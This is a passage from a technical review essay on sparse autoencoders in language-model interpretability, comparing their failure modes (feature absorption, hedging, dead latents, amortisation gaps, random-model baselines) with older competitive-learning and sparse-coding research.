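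Seed dependence also makes it harder to compare designs. If two runs of the same design differ more than the averages of two designs do, a small advantage for one design may be due to chance. Barez and colleagues note that few published comparisons have rigorously accounted for this.

### Absorbed and mixed features

A latent that seems to have a clear meaning can still fail to activate on some inputs that fit it. David Chanin and colleagues studied latents that seemed to detect the first letter of a word. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a "starts with S" latent fails to activate for the word "short", but a separate latent for "short" does. Chanin and colleagues call this *feature absorption* because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general one's direction.

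The small dictionaries used earlier show how it happens. Suppose the direction (1, 0) represents "starts with S" and (0, 1) represents what else distinguishes "short". Other words that start with S give (1, 0), and "short" gives (1, 1). A dictionary with these two directions needs both latents for "short", and their activations add up to 2. If training replaces (0, 1) with the diagonal (0.707, 0.707), a single latent reproduces "short" with an activation of 1.414. Both dictionaries reconstruct every word perfectly, but the second has the lower penalty. The encoder can switch off the "starts with S" latent for "short" by giving it the weights (1, −1), which produce 1 for the other words and 0 for "short".

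A better method of sparse inference would not help here, because the code with only the diagonal direction is already the sparsest one, and is the solution that lateral inhibition was supposed to reach in the earlier example. The mistake is to assume that the sparsest description is also the one people would find most natural, which is false when one feature always implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues examined hundreds of sparse autoencoders and concluded that changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary was unlikely to solve the problem.

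Absorption is easy to miss because the examples that activate a latent do not include the words it skips. To detect it, researchers train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples, to recognize the same concept. They then look for inputs where the probe responds strongly, the latent is off, and another active latent points partly in the probe's direction. This method works only for concepts that someone has thought of and labelled. Absorption also makes a latent an unreliable way to detect a dangerous concept unless researchers have checked for such exceptions.

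Absorption is inherent in a cluster with one winner. If one unit detects pairs that begin with A and another detects AB, they cannot both be active, so the general unit misses AB whenever the specific one wins. Rumelhart and Zipser had no reason to consider this a fault because they wanted each cluster to divide the patterns into separate groups.

Their "unnatural" grouping of letters is closer to another fault, the mixing of correlated features. In that experiment, the units learned to group A with B and S with E because the letters in each pair appeared with the same second letter. In 2025 Chanin and colleagues described a similar effect in autoencoders, which they called *feature hedging*. When an autoencoder has fewer latents than there are features to represent, a latent for one feature takes on part of another that often occurs with it.

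Suppose feature 1 has the direction (1, 0), feature 2 has the direction (0, 1), and there is only one latent, which has an activation of 1 whenever feature 1 is present and is otherwise off. The direction that minimizes the squared error is

d = (1, P(2 | 1) − P(2 | not 1))

where P(2 | 1) is the probability of feature 2 when feature 1 is present. If these probabilities are 0.30 and 0.05, the latent's direction is (1, 0.25), although a pure detector of feature 1 would have (1, 0). Rumelhart and Zipser's weights likewise settled in proportion to the probability that each input line was active when the unit won.

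The subtraction comes from a sparse autoencoder's fixed offset, which accounts for how common feature 2 is without feature 1. If the two features are independent, feature 2 is equally likely with or without feature 1, so no mixing occurs. The 1985 rule had no such offset, so its weights included anything common, whether or not it was correlated with the rest of the pattern. A competitive unit also could not leave the second letter to another unit in its cluster, since only one could win. In a sparse autoencoder, a wider dictionary can reduce mixing by giving feature 2 its own latent, but it also leaves more room for specific latents such as the one for "short", so it may replace one fault with the other.

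### What the reference lists show

These parallels raise the question of whether the people who built sparse autoencoders knew the earlier work. Of the seven relevant groups of sources, Cunningham and colleagues cite Fukushima's *Cognitron*, as well as Olshausen and Field. Gao and colleagues cite Olshausen and Field, as well as Makhzani and Frey. Neither paper cites the other four: Grossberg, Rumelhart and Zipser, Földiák, and Rozell and colleagues.

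The other two early studies are linked to sparse coding, but their authors may also have drawn on competitive learning. Bricken and colleagues refer readers to "Why Sparseness?", the section of Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper that the toy-model researchers had also cited. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge present their method as sparse coding in their 2022 Conjecture report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*.

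Sparse autoencoders therefore inherited the sparse, overcomplete dictionary from earlier work. Gao and colleagues also took the rule of keeping the k largest latents from Makhzani and Frey. Cunningham and colleagues cite the *Cognitron* only as a source for the ReLU.

The remedies for dead latents look like rediscoveries. Gao and colleagues compare their auxiliary loss to "ghost grads", which Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton published at Anthropic in January 2024, but do not mention leaky learning or the conscience mechanism. They cite K-SVD for its way of recalculating activations, not for its replacement of unused elements. Bricken and colleagues present resampling as something they found to work during training. The warnings about category size and starting weights also seem to have been lost, since neither paper cites the 1985 experiments and researchers had to measure these effects again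 in much larger networks.

A missing citation doesn't prove that a researcher didn't know a work. Trenton Bricken, for example, had studied sparse codes in both brains and machines, and one chapter of Bricken's thesis shows that networks trained with noise develop the edge-like and round receptive fields familiar from vision research. Researchers can also pick up an idea from an intermediate paper, a lecture or a conversation, and they rarely cite what they regard as common knowledge. Someone who had never read about competitive learning could have learned the idea of several winners from Makhzani and Frey.

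The four studies are also not independent of each other. Sharkey led the 2022 report and co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. Conjecture thanked Bricken for comments, and Gao and colleagues thanked Bricken, Cunningham and Sharkey. If one of these researchers overlooked a source, the others could easily have overlooked it too.

Knowing the older work would probably have saved researchers only a little effort on dead latents. In September 2023 Cunningham and colleagues could not reliably train overcomplete dictionaries on MLP layers, and Bricken and colleagues published their resampling method the following month. K-SVD's replacement rule might have shortened the search. The remedies of the 1980s would have needed changes, because leaky learning pulls units toward the average and a conscience mechanism discourages rare features. The older literature could also have slowed researchers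 down, since the classic dictionary-learning methods that Bricken and colleagues tried overfit badly.

The older experiments would have been more useful as a warning. Rumelhart and Zipser showed in 1985 that the number of units and the starting weights could both change the categories a network learned. In 2016, Arora and colleagues trained their dictionaries of word meanings repeatedly from different starting points and compared the results. Anyone working with a sparse autoencoder in 2023 could have done the same check with one more training run, and found how many of its latents failed to recur before naming them.

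## Competition and structure that sparse autoencoders left out

Researchers soon found remedies for dead latents because a dictionary full of them was hard to overlook. Other parts of the older methods were easier to leave out, since an autoencoder without them still trained and produced latents that people could name. The most basic part left out was competition between units responding to an input.

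### Explaining away

Wet grass may mean rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely, although a wet roof is no direct evidence about the sprinkler. Statisticians call this *explaining away*. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain lateral inhibition in sparse coding. Once one dictionary element accounts for part of the input, that part no longer counts as evidence for the others. A standard sparse autoencoder has no such step, so it doesn't reduce a latent's total when another latent makes it redundant.

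Speed was the main reason for dropping this competition. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares a trained encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit. The encoder was about 11,000 times as fast with an ordinary dictionary, and 2.6 times as fast with a special dictionary that allowed selection in a single round.

This speed comes with an *amortisation gap*, the difference between the code that an encoder produces and the best code that an unrestricted method could find. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that a standard encoder must have this gap if there are more features than dimensions and at least two features can be active together. The gap exists even when the input fully determines the right code.

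The proof starts with features that occur alone. Latent 1 must give the right amount for feature 1, and its total must be zero or negative for feature 2. When both features occur, their contributions to latent 1 add up, and the sum must still be the right amount for feature 1, so feature 2 must contribute exactly zero. The same applies to every other feature, so latent 1's weights must be at right angles to all the other features' directions. In a plane, nonzero weights can be at right angles to only one line, so three features are already too many. This worst-case result proves that the encoder gets some codes wrong, but not how many or how badly.

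*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives the inhibition in the locally competitive algorithm from the conditions for an optimal sparse code. A standard encoder doesn't need inhibition if all the directions are at right angles, or if no two have a positive dot product. The second condition allows at most two features per dimension, as in the opposite pairs that the toy model of superposition learned.

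O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on artificial eight-dimensional data with 16 features, three of which were active at a time. When each method had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, the codes from iterative sparse coding correlated with the true ones over 10 per cent better than the autoencoder's. The team then trained three kinds of encoder, each with 16,896 latents, on activations from GPT-2 Small, and had GPT-4o write and test descriptions of 500 random latents from each.

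| | Standard encoder | Encoder with a hidden layer | Locally competitive algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.070 |
| Active latents per token | 36 | 31 | 19 |
| Dead latents | 11% | 22% | none |
| Median score of descriptions | about 0.6 | 0.83 | about 0.6 |

Lateral inhibition gave a sparser code without dead latents, but the latents were no easier to describe than the standard encoder's. The encoder with a hidden layer, which had no inhibition between latents, did much better. O'Neill and colleagues attributed the weak result for lateral inhibition to poor training, since they had not optimised their competitive algorithm for data on this scale. The scores also reflect only the examples that activated each latent most strongly. Still, the hidden layer's success is evidence against Bricken and colleagues' worry that a more powerful encoder would find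 unnatural features.

Better inference after training may also fail to help if the autoencoder has learned a poor dictionary. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested autoencoders on new combinations of familiar concepts. For example, the training data might pair concept 1 with 2 and concept 2 with 3, but never 1 with 3. The encoders handled the new combinations badly, while an iterative solver with the true dictionary recovered the concepts almost perfectly. But when the researchers gave the solver the autoencoder's dictionary instead, the problem remained, because many of the learned directions were wrong.

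The codes determine how a dictionary changes during training, so poor codes can lead to a poor dictionary. This suggests restoring competition during training as well as afterwards. Vafaii and colleagues, who include Bruno Olshausen, did so with a model called BeFOND that has no encoder. Each latent is either on or off, and the model estimates the probability r_i that latent *i* is on. The estimate depends on an internal level u_i. If the noise has variance 1 in every dimension, their equations reduce to

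du_i/dt = d_i · x − Σ_(j≠i) (d_i · d_j) r_j − ½|d_i|² − β(u_i − u_i⁰)

r_i = 1/(1 + e^(−u_i))

The first term measures how well the input matches element d_i. The second is the inhibition from overlapping elements, as in the locally competitive algorithm. The last two terms keep a latent off unless the evidence for it is strong enough, given how often it is on (u_i⁰).

BeFOND also has a new learning rule that makes rare and common features learn at the same rate. Unlike DeSieno's conscience mechanism, the rule allows a feature to stay rare.

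On activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, BeFOND outperformed several recent autoencoders at detecting concepts with single latents and at changing one attribute of a subject without affecting others. It kept improving as the dictionary grew to 524,000 latents, while the others mostly levelled off. At that size, after training on about 6 million tokens, it detected concepts as well as a set of published autoencoders trained on 8 billion. The reduction in computation must be smaller than the reduction in tokens, because each token needs repeated updates. The Gemma results don't separate the effect of competition from that of the new learning rule, but tests on artificial data showed that competition mattered more as features overlapped more.

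Inhibition between outputs can fail when one pattern contains another. Suppose one unit detects the inputs *ab* and another detects *abc*, and each unit's weights add up to 1. Both units then receive a total of 1 from *abc*, so neither wins. Spratling and Johnson (2002), in *Pre-integration lateral inhibition enhances unsupervised learning*, made units compete for inputs instead. An active unit blocks its inputs from reaching other units, so the *abc* unit can block *a* and *b* from reaching the *ab* unit while still receiving *c*. In all 25 runs, a network of six units learned six such overlapping patterns, one per unit. It also responded to *abcde* by activating its units for *abc* and *de*.

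### Subtract and repeat

Concepts are often nested too, as corgis are within dogs. This was the main motivation for the matching-pursuit autoencoder that Valérie Costa, Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025. Its encoder subtracts a fixed offset from the input and then runs matching pursuit, which repeatedly finds the dictionary element that best matches the remainder and subtracts its contribution.

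The network uses the same dictionary for encoding and reconstruction, so it has about half as many weights as a standard autoencoder. After each step, the remainder is at right angles to the element just subtracted, and the error never increases. Encoding is again slow because each choice depends on the previous one, so a code with 32 active latents takes about 32 searches through the dictionary.

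In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with a known hierarchy. The data had 11 parent concepts, three of which had three children each. Every input contained one parent and at most one of its children, and the amounts of the two varied independently. Parents were at right angles to their children, but the researchers could make siblings overlap.

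Standard ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders showed feature absorption, mixing the parent feature's direction into the child's and underestimating the parent when a child was present. The matching-pursuit autoencoder exactly recovered the whole dictionary when siblings did not overlap. It still recovered the codes at an overlap of 0.3, but succeeded only partly at 0.6, and at 0.9 it used a single child latent for each parent.

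The test suited the new method because its parent and child directions were at right angles, the only case in which subtracting a parent leaves its child untouched. The other autoencoders also had to meet a sparsity target of 1.36 active latents, while the matching-pursuit encoder continued until the remainder was small or its set of active latents stopped changing. Pressure for sparsity rewards absorption, so some of the improvement may come from removing that pressure rather than from subtraction. Costa and colleagues did not claim that the design was better in general, and warned that it may work poorly for flat or tangled sets of concepts.

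On activations from four image models, the matching-pursuit autoencoder reconstructed more accurately than the standard designs with the same number of active latents. In autoencoders trained on both pictures and captions, most of the standard latents responded to only one of the two, while many matching-pursuit latents responded to both. The evidence for language is thinner because it comes from a four-layer model with about a million parameters, trained on simple stories. Allowing more active latents than in training kept reducing the matching-pursuit autoencoder's error but sharply increased the TopK autoencoder's.

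The learned directions overlapped more overall than those of standard autoencoders, but those active on the same input overlapped less. Costa and colleagues suggest that one-pass encoders tend to learn directions with little overlap because they can't correct for overlap later. On handwritten digits, the first directions matching pursuit selected looked like whole digits and later ones added pen strokes, similar to the progression in Mozer's stages.

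*From Flat to Hierarchical* cites Mallat and Zhang's paper on matching pursuit among its 146 references, but not Mozer's paper or any work on multistep vector quantization. The researchers therefore took subtraction from signal processing. Nothing suggests they knew that a competitive network had used it 35 years earlier.

### General and specific latents

Mozer could drop the later stages of a trained network and still get a reasonable picture from the earlier ones. *Matryoshka* autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, have a similar property. Bart Bussmann and colleagues developed them for language models in 2025. The latents have a fixed order, and several sets of them, each containing the previous one, must reconstruct the input on their own:

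loss = Σ_m |x − x̂_m|² + α L_aux

Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents, and L_aux is the extra loss for dead latents. A small first set can reconstruct the input well only if its latents are general, so the more specific latents come later.

The earlier example of absorption shows why this helps. Words that start with S have the direction (1, 0), and "short" is (1, 1). Absorption turns off the general latent for "short", and a diagonal latent reconstructs the whole word. With an L1 penalty of λ = 0.4, this lowers the loss by about 0.23, because the activations add up to 1.414 instead of 2. If the general latent also has to reconstruct the input alone, its error on "short" is 1 when it is on, because it produces (1, 0), and 2 when absorption has turned it off. Absorption then adds 1 to the loss, which outweighs the 0.23 it removes.

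The small first set has a drawback. Latents that must work alone tend to include parts of correlated features, which Chanin and colleagues called hedging. If 5 per cent of the S words were "short", the best direction for a lone latent that is active for every S word would be (1, 0.05) instead of (1, 0). In the test with parents and children, the Matryoshka autoencoder avoided absorption in only some of its runs. In those runs, the sibling directions it learned overlapped negatively, although the true directions did not.

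*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) builds the hierarchy into the network. Each general latent has its own small autoencoder, which runs only when that latent is active. A latent for "corgi" therefore cannot be active unless the one for "dog" is. The design also saves computation, since most of the small autoencoders are off for any given input.

### Regions, curves and neighbours

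Hierarchy is only one kind of structure that a list of separate directions can miss. In 2025 Sai Sumedh Hindupur and colleagues showed that the encoder itself limits the shape of the concepts an autoencoder can find. They described the common encoders with a single formula:

z = argmin_(s ∈ S) |s − (Wx + b)|²

The encoder computes the latents' totals, Wx + b, and chooses the code closest to them in a permitted set S. For ReLU, S contains every code without negative entries. For TopK, the code must also have at most k nonzero entries. S determines the region of inputs where a latent can be active. With ReLU, this region has the flat boundary described earlier. TopK adds competition between the totals, which favours concepts that differ in direction.

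According to Zhang and colleagues, a single ReLU latent can separate a concept from everything else if and only if the smallest convex region around the concept's examples does not touch the smallest convex region around all the other examples. Even three points on a line can violate this condition. If only the middle point belongs to the concept, no ReLU latent can be active for it and off for both ends.

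Hindupur and colleagues therefore designed an encoder that measures an input's distance from a learned prototype and makes the latents compete for a fixed total of activation. A unit based on distance can respond to the middle point alone. On artificial data, this encoder found concepts that the standard encoders missed. Mozer and DeSieno had also chosen winners by distance.

The middle of a range matters because many concepts are ordered. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined activations for ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B. The activations formed smooth curves and surfaces, or *manifolds*, on which similar values lay close together. The days formed a circle. When the researchers moved the activations gradually from one day to the next, the model's predictions also changed gradually, which suggests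 the model uses this arrangement.

An autoencoder can represent such a curve with a small group of latents whose activations vary along it, or with separate latents that each cover one stretch. For example, if the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, four latents pointing right, left, up and down can reproduce every day, but their activations add up to 1.27 on average. With one latent per day, the sum is always 1. An L1 penalty on this sum therefore favours seven separate latents, none of which encodes that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday.

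Bhalla and colleagues found that real autoencoders mix the two solutions. Some latents cover narrow stretches of the curve and others overlap them, so no single latent reveals the curve. This may also explain why dictionaries differ between training runs, since one curve can be divided in many equally good ways. Latents with overlapping ranges resemble the coarse coding of 1986, and labeling them one at a time misses what they represent together.

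Older methods had ways to keep related units together. In Kohonen's maps, neighbours learned together. In 2001 Aapo Hyvärinen and Patrik Hoyer extended independent component analysis so that units close together on a grid tended to be active together. Kavukcuoglu, LeCun and colleagues added a similar arrangement to their amortised encoder in 2009, with the penalty

Σ_g √(Σ_(i ∈ g) z_i²)

where each g is a group of neighbouring units. If two units in the same group are active at 1, the penalty is 1.414. If they are in separate groups, it is 2. An L1 penalty would be 2 in both cases, so it gives related units no reason to be neighbours.

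So even the research group that pioneered amortised encoders had a version with neighbourhoods. A map requires someone to choose the grid's shape, and it offered little to researchers who wanted to name latents one by one. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked for related latents after training, by measuring which ones tended to be active together and which tended to exclude each other. On artificial data, this method recovered the groups of latents that belonged to each manifold. They cautioned that it is less reliable when individual latents each respond to several things.

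### Order in time

The usual training procedure also discards the order of the text. Bricken and colleagues, for example, shuffled their activations before training, which gives the autoencoder a varied mix of examples at each step. But consecutive words often share a topic, and older networks had used this kind of continuity as a substitute for labels.

In 1991 Földiák trained units on moving patterns with a rule that depends on a unit's recent activity:

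ȳ_i(t) = (1 − δ) ȳ_i(t−1) + δ y_i(t)

Δw_ij = α ȳ_i(t) (x_j(t) − w_ij)

Here ȳ_i is a running average of the unit's activation. When a line moves, the unit that responded to its old position still has a high average, so it also learns the new position. Fukushima's Neocognitron got its tolerance for shifts from fixed connections, but Földiák's units learned this tolerance from movement. Slow feature analysis, which Laurenz Wiskott and Terrence Sejnowski published in 2002, looks directly for the properties of the input that change most slowly.

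Sparse autoencoders began to use word order in 2025. Usha Bhalla and colleagues divided the latents into two sets and added a loss that encourages one set to respond similarly to neighbouring tokens. These latents came to represent topics and meanings more smoothly, while the others could follow grammar from word to word, and reconstruction did not get worse. Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues instead split each activation into a part that can be predicted from the preceding text and a part that is new. Both methods rely on some properties of a text lasting longer than others. Penalizing all change would be a mistake, since grammar can change with every word.

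Continuity can also come from the design of the dictionary. In *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators*, Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar (2025) tested autoencoders on images of a digit moving across a picture. The standard autoencoder switched latents as the digit moved. Theirs kept using the same ones, because each latent had a map of where its pattern occurred, like a plane of the Neocognitron, instead of a single activation. They trained it on separate frames, without information about the order of the frames. The result is for images, where a shift in position has a clear meaning, and does not carry over directly to text.

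### Models that are sparse from the start

In the Cognitron, each layer's sparse activity was the next layer's input during learning, so the whole network adapted to it. Researchers fit a sparse autoencoder to a language model that has already finished training, so the autoencoder does not influence what the model learns. This lets them study models that people use without reducing their performance. But the reconstruction is never exact, and the latents may describe the activations using features that the model does not use in its computation.

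Barez and colleagues list several ways to train a model to be easier to interpret, including sparse features, sparse weights and sparse attention. Anthropic's researchers had tried restricting activations alone, both with softmax linear units and with models that allowed only one active unit at a time, and found the results disappointing.

In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI restricted a transformer's weights. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand stayed nonzero. They also limited activations, to about one in four. A unit with few connections can't easily help spread a feature over many others. The weights compete to stay nonzero, somewhat as they competed for a fixed total in Rosenblatt's perceptron, but the model still learns from its prediction errors.

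To find out how a model performed a task, the researchers removed as many units and connections as they could without making the model fail at it. The parts that remained were on average about 16 times smaller than those left in ordinary models with similar prediction accuracy. One task was to close quoted text in a computer program with the right kind of quotation mark. One unit detected quotation marks, and another distinguished single from double ones. The attention mechanism used the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

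This is better evidence than a list of labels, because the researchers could follow the computation from input to output through individual weights. But a weight-sparse model needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability, partly because graphics processors handle scattered weights inefficiently. For a model of fixed size, greater sparsity also made predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights.

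Training a model together with a dictionary can reduce the loss in performance. In 2023 Alex Tamkin and colleagues replaced the activations inside language models with sums of a few vectors from a learned list, and trained the models further under this restriction. Each vector was either chosen or not, as in Mozer's network, and performance fell only modestly. *Monet*, presented by Jungwoo Park and colleagues in 2025, builds a very large set of small specialised parts into each layer from the start and uses only a few for each token. It performed roughly as well as ordinary models of similar size. In these designs, the dictionary is part of the model's computation, so there is no separate reconstruction to check. Its elements can still be polysemantic, because the training rewards accurate predictions whether or not each element has a single meaning.

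## Expectations about machine-learned concepts, 2023–2026

Most of these designs are meant to bring a dictionary closer to the features a model uses, which assumes that such features exist and that a sparse method can find them. Sparse autoencoder researchers often expected that each concept has its own unit or direction, that favoring sparse codes picks out the true ones, and that a large enough dictionary contains them all.

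The first expectation resembles Barlow's neuron doctrine, with a direction in place of a cell. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, following Costa and colleagues, describes activations as combining "a large set of approximately orthogonal directions, each aligned with human-interpretable concepts". Some researchers had seen the connection by 2025, when Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues cited Barlow's 1972 paper for the idea of a feature and returned to the old dispute about single neurons in *From superposition to sparse codes*. The builders of the first sparse autoencoders also cited Olshausen and Field, who had cited Barlow. It is plausible, but not established, that the doctrine came with Olshausen and Field's method.

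The second expectation has the best-documented link to the older work. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, call superposition in visual data "one of the foundational observations of computational neuroscience" and credit it to Olshausen and Field. Klindt and colleagues also cite them when proposing sparse coding as a way to recover concepts. But Olshausen and Field concluded only that sparseness and accurate reconstruction were enough to produce filters like those in the cortex. They did not show that the filters were the true parts of anything except their artificial test pictures.

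On the third expectation, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the long-term aim of Anthropic's team as "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models" by decomposing them into components. Peng and colleagues similarly find it natural to ask whether researchers can "identify all of the concepts that a language model encodes". Barlow had held that the senses represent a stimulus as completely as possible, and Aharon and colleagues had proved that enough examples can determine a whole dictionary. These earlier ideas only resemble the expectation, and the Circuits research on image models is a more direct source.

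### Concepts that add up

If concepts have directions, the representation of two concepts together should be roughly the sum of their separate representations. Klindt and colleagues take this condition from a definition that Smolensky published in 1990:

r(A and B) = r(A) + r(B)

They tested it with pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together. In an image model's activations, the vectors for the first two pictures added up to approximately the vector for the third. Ten more examples supported the result, while the same test on raw pixels showed no such effect. Subtracting the vector for a ball from the one for a pink ball and adding the one for an elephant gave a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to that of a pink elephant. "Pink" kept much the same direction in two contexts, unlike coffee in Smolensky's 1988 example, whose representation changed with its container.

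Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that a sum does not show which features belong to the same object. This is the binding problem, already known in 1986. A blue triangle with a red square would have the same sum as a red triangle with a blue square. Addition also does not show which directions are the concepts. If "pink" and "elephant" each have a direction, so does any mixture of the two, and the equation holds for mixtures too.

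Some researchers have meanwhile returned to studying single units. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field abandoned them because it misread the evidence. The first published example of superposition was a circuit in the image model InceptionV1, in which a car feature seemed to spread over several units that detect dogs. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, reports that no later unit reads that combination back out, so the network was not storing the car there. Cammarata also changed the model's architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, keeping the size and training data the same, and found that the share of last-layer units that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100 per cent.

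For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles", meaning the positive or negative side of a unit, have one main job. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, by contrast, Bricken and colleagues' rater could not form a hypothesis about the typical unit of a one-layer transformer. Besides studying a different model, Cammarata uses a different standard, counting related offshoots as part of one job. For example, a unit that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished unit might call it polysemantic. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and accepts that the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count.

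Tests of what units can do are less sensitive to such judgements. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose units by the text that activated them and their effects on the output, with no further training. These units generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with these units worked about as well as using trained methods. In a companion article, Shone and Dunlap also found that units rarely add two unrelated concepts at once, but that models store facts in a distributed way. If these results hold up, many concepts have their own unit in the model, as Barlow would have expected, and the case for using a second network to separate them is weaker than it seemed in 2023.

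### Proofs of recovery

Klindt and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect sparse methods to work. Their argument starts with a theorem by Reizinger and colleagues about networks trained to classify objects. Under certain assumptions, such a network's activations are a linear function of the hidden properties that generated the data. If only a few of those properties are present at a time, results from compressed sensing then say when the activations contain enough information to recover them:

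M > C K log(N/K)

Here M is the number of units in the layer, N is the number of concepts, K is the largest number present at once, and C is a constant. Arora and colleagues' word vectors had 300 dimensions, and their dictionary had 2,000 elements, with at most five used per word. With C = 1 and natural logarithms, recovery needs only about 30 dimensions. It needs about 3,500 for 34 million concepts, the size of the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, with 300 present at once. Klindt and colleagues compared that case with a layer of 4,096 units, the width of an open Llama model, and found it just large enough. Their plots leave out C, however, and if C were 2 the layer would be far too small.

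The two parts of the argument make different assumptions. The theorem assumes that the network has as many dimensions as there are hidden properties, whereas compressed sensing is needed only because there are more properties than dimensions. The theorem also assumes that the classifier has reached the best possible solution and that the properties are dense rather than sparse. Klindt and colleagues list these gaps as open problems. They also concede that some people find the starting point controversial, since assuming a fixed set of hidden properties behind the data is "akin to positing the existence of an ideal Platonic reality".

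A more practical objection is that the directions may overlap. Compressed sensing works well when they are spread out as if at random, but a trained model can benefit from placing related concepts close together. The network in Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart's example could apply what it learned about chimpanzees to gorillas only because their patterns overlapped. Barez and colleagues consider high overlap probably unavoidable in language models. When overlap is high, Tropp's bound guarantees recovery only for codes with very few active elements, so the overlap that lets a model generalize may also prevent a unique decomposition.

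Even a successful recovery would be hard to recognize, because nobody has a list of a model's true features to compare with the result. Klindt and colleagues suggest using interpretability as a substitute, on the assumption that a true feature is easier to interpret than a mixture. But they point out that how well a set of examples fits together depends on what the person judging it has in mind. Asked to find the odd one out among "apple", "orange" and "android", a person might choose "android" because the others are fruits, or "orange" because the others suggest operating systems.

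### Autoencoders on random networks

If easily described latents are evidence of what a model has learned, an untrained model should not produce them. Bricken and colleagues had already compared a trained one-layer transformer with a scrambled one, and Heap and colleagues extended the comparison to Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

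- the trained model
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the learned word vectors kept
- the model as it was before training began
- a control in which every token received a new random vector each time it occurred

For each version, they trained TopK autoencoders on 100 million tokens, with 32 latents active per token. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote descriptions of 100 latents from each autoencoder. It then used each description to judge whether marked tokens in new text activated the latent.

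In the smaller models, the randomized versions scored lower than the trained version. In the largest model, the randomized and trained versions scored similarly at every layer tested, while the control scored close to chance. On standard measures of reconstruction, the randomized models were also closer to the trained model than to the control. A good score therefore does not establish that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned.

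The latents differed, however, in how widely their activation was spread over different tokens, which Heap and colleagues measured using entropy. A latent active for only one token has an entropy of zero, and one whose activation is divided equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained model, entropy rose from layer to layer, which fits the idea that later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the randomized models, it was generally lower and did not show this rise. The randomized models' latents mostly detected one token or a few, which makes them easy to describe.

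One possible explanation is that text is already sparse. A word such as "serendipitous" is rare and has a definite meaning, and a random network may preserve enough of that structure for an autoencoder to find it. Heap and colleagues showed with a small artificial example that this can happen, but did not establish that it is the cause. If it is, the parts the autoencoder recovers are real, but they come from the text. The result may also depend on the data. In an earlier study of chess games by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. Useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the way that words are.

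The edge filters of the 1990s were similarly ambiguous, since they were better evidence about photographs than about the visual cortex. Later comparisons between artificial networks and brains have the same limitation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) matched the latents of image models with the responses of small blocks of tissue in the visual cortex of eight people. The highest cosine similarity was 0.76, but the best match for each block averaged only about 0.24. Latents that matched regions selective for faces or food often responded to faces or food too. This shows that both systems respond to some of the same things, but not how either computes its responses.

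Better recordings have not settled the matter for the brain either. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, writes that a theory linking neural computation to intelligent behaviour "remains elusive" after a decade of major advances in measurement. Ba's group uses sparse autoencoders to decompose the activity of nerve cells, for instance to separate dopamine neurons' responses to a stimulus's value from their responses to its salience. Ba still asks of such components, "Are these really the ground-truth components/features?" People who study language models have a great advantage here because they can change any activation and run the model again, but they don't use this advantage if they only label features.

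### Scores that disagree

The vision study *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* tested whether common quality measures agree. It covered 27 combinations of three autoencoder designs, three image models and three sets of photographs. A program wrote captions for 16 squares of each picture, and the language model Gemma used the captions to describe each latent and score the description, much as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had done for Cunningham and colleagues. A second score, for monosemanticity, depends on the similarity among the images that activate a latent.

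| | ReLU with L1 penalty | TopK | Matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents active | about 50% | about 20% | 0.8% |
| Largest overlap between two directions | 0.21–0.31 | 0.75–1.00 | 0.84–0.99 |
| Average description score | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Average monosemanticity score | 0.040 | 0.022 | 0.006 |

All 27 autoencoders reconstructed at least 89 per cent of the variance, but accurate reconstruction did not ensure interpretable latents. Matching pursuit ranked first among the designs on one of the two interpretability scores and last on the other. Across all the combinations, sparser codes were associated with more overlap between directions, although the linear representation hypothesis calls for both sparse codes and little overlap.

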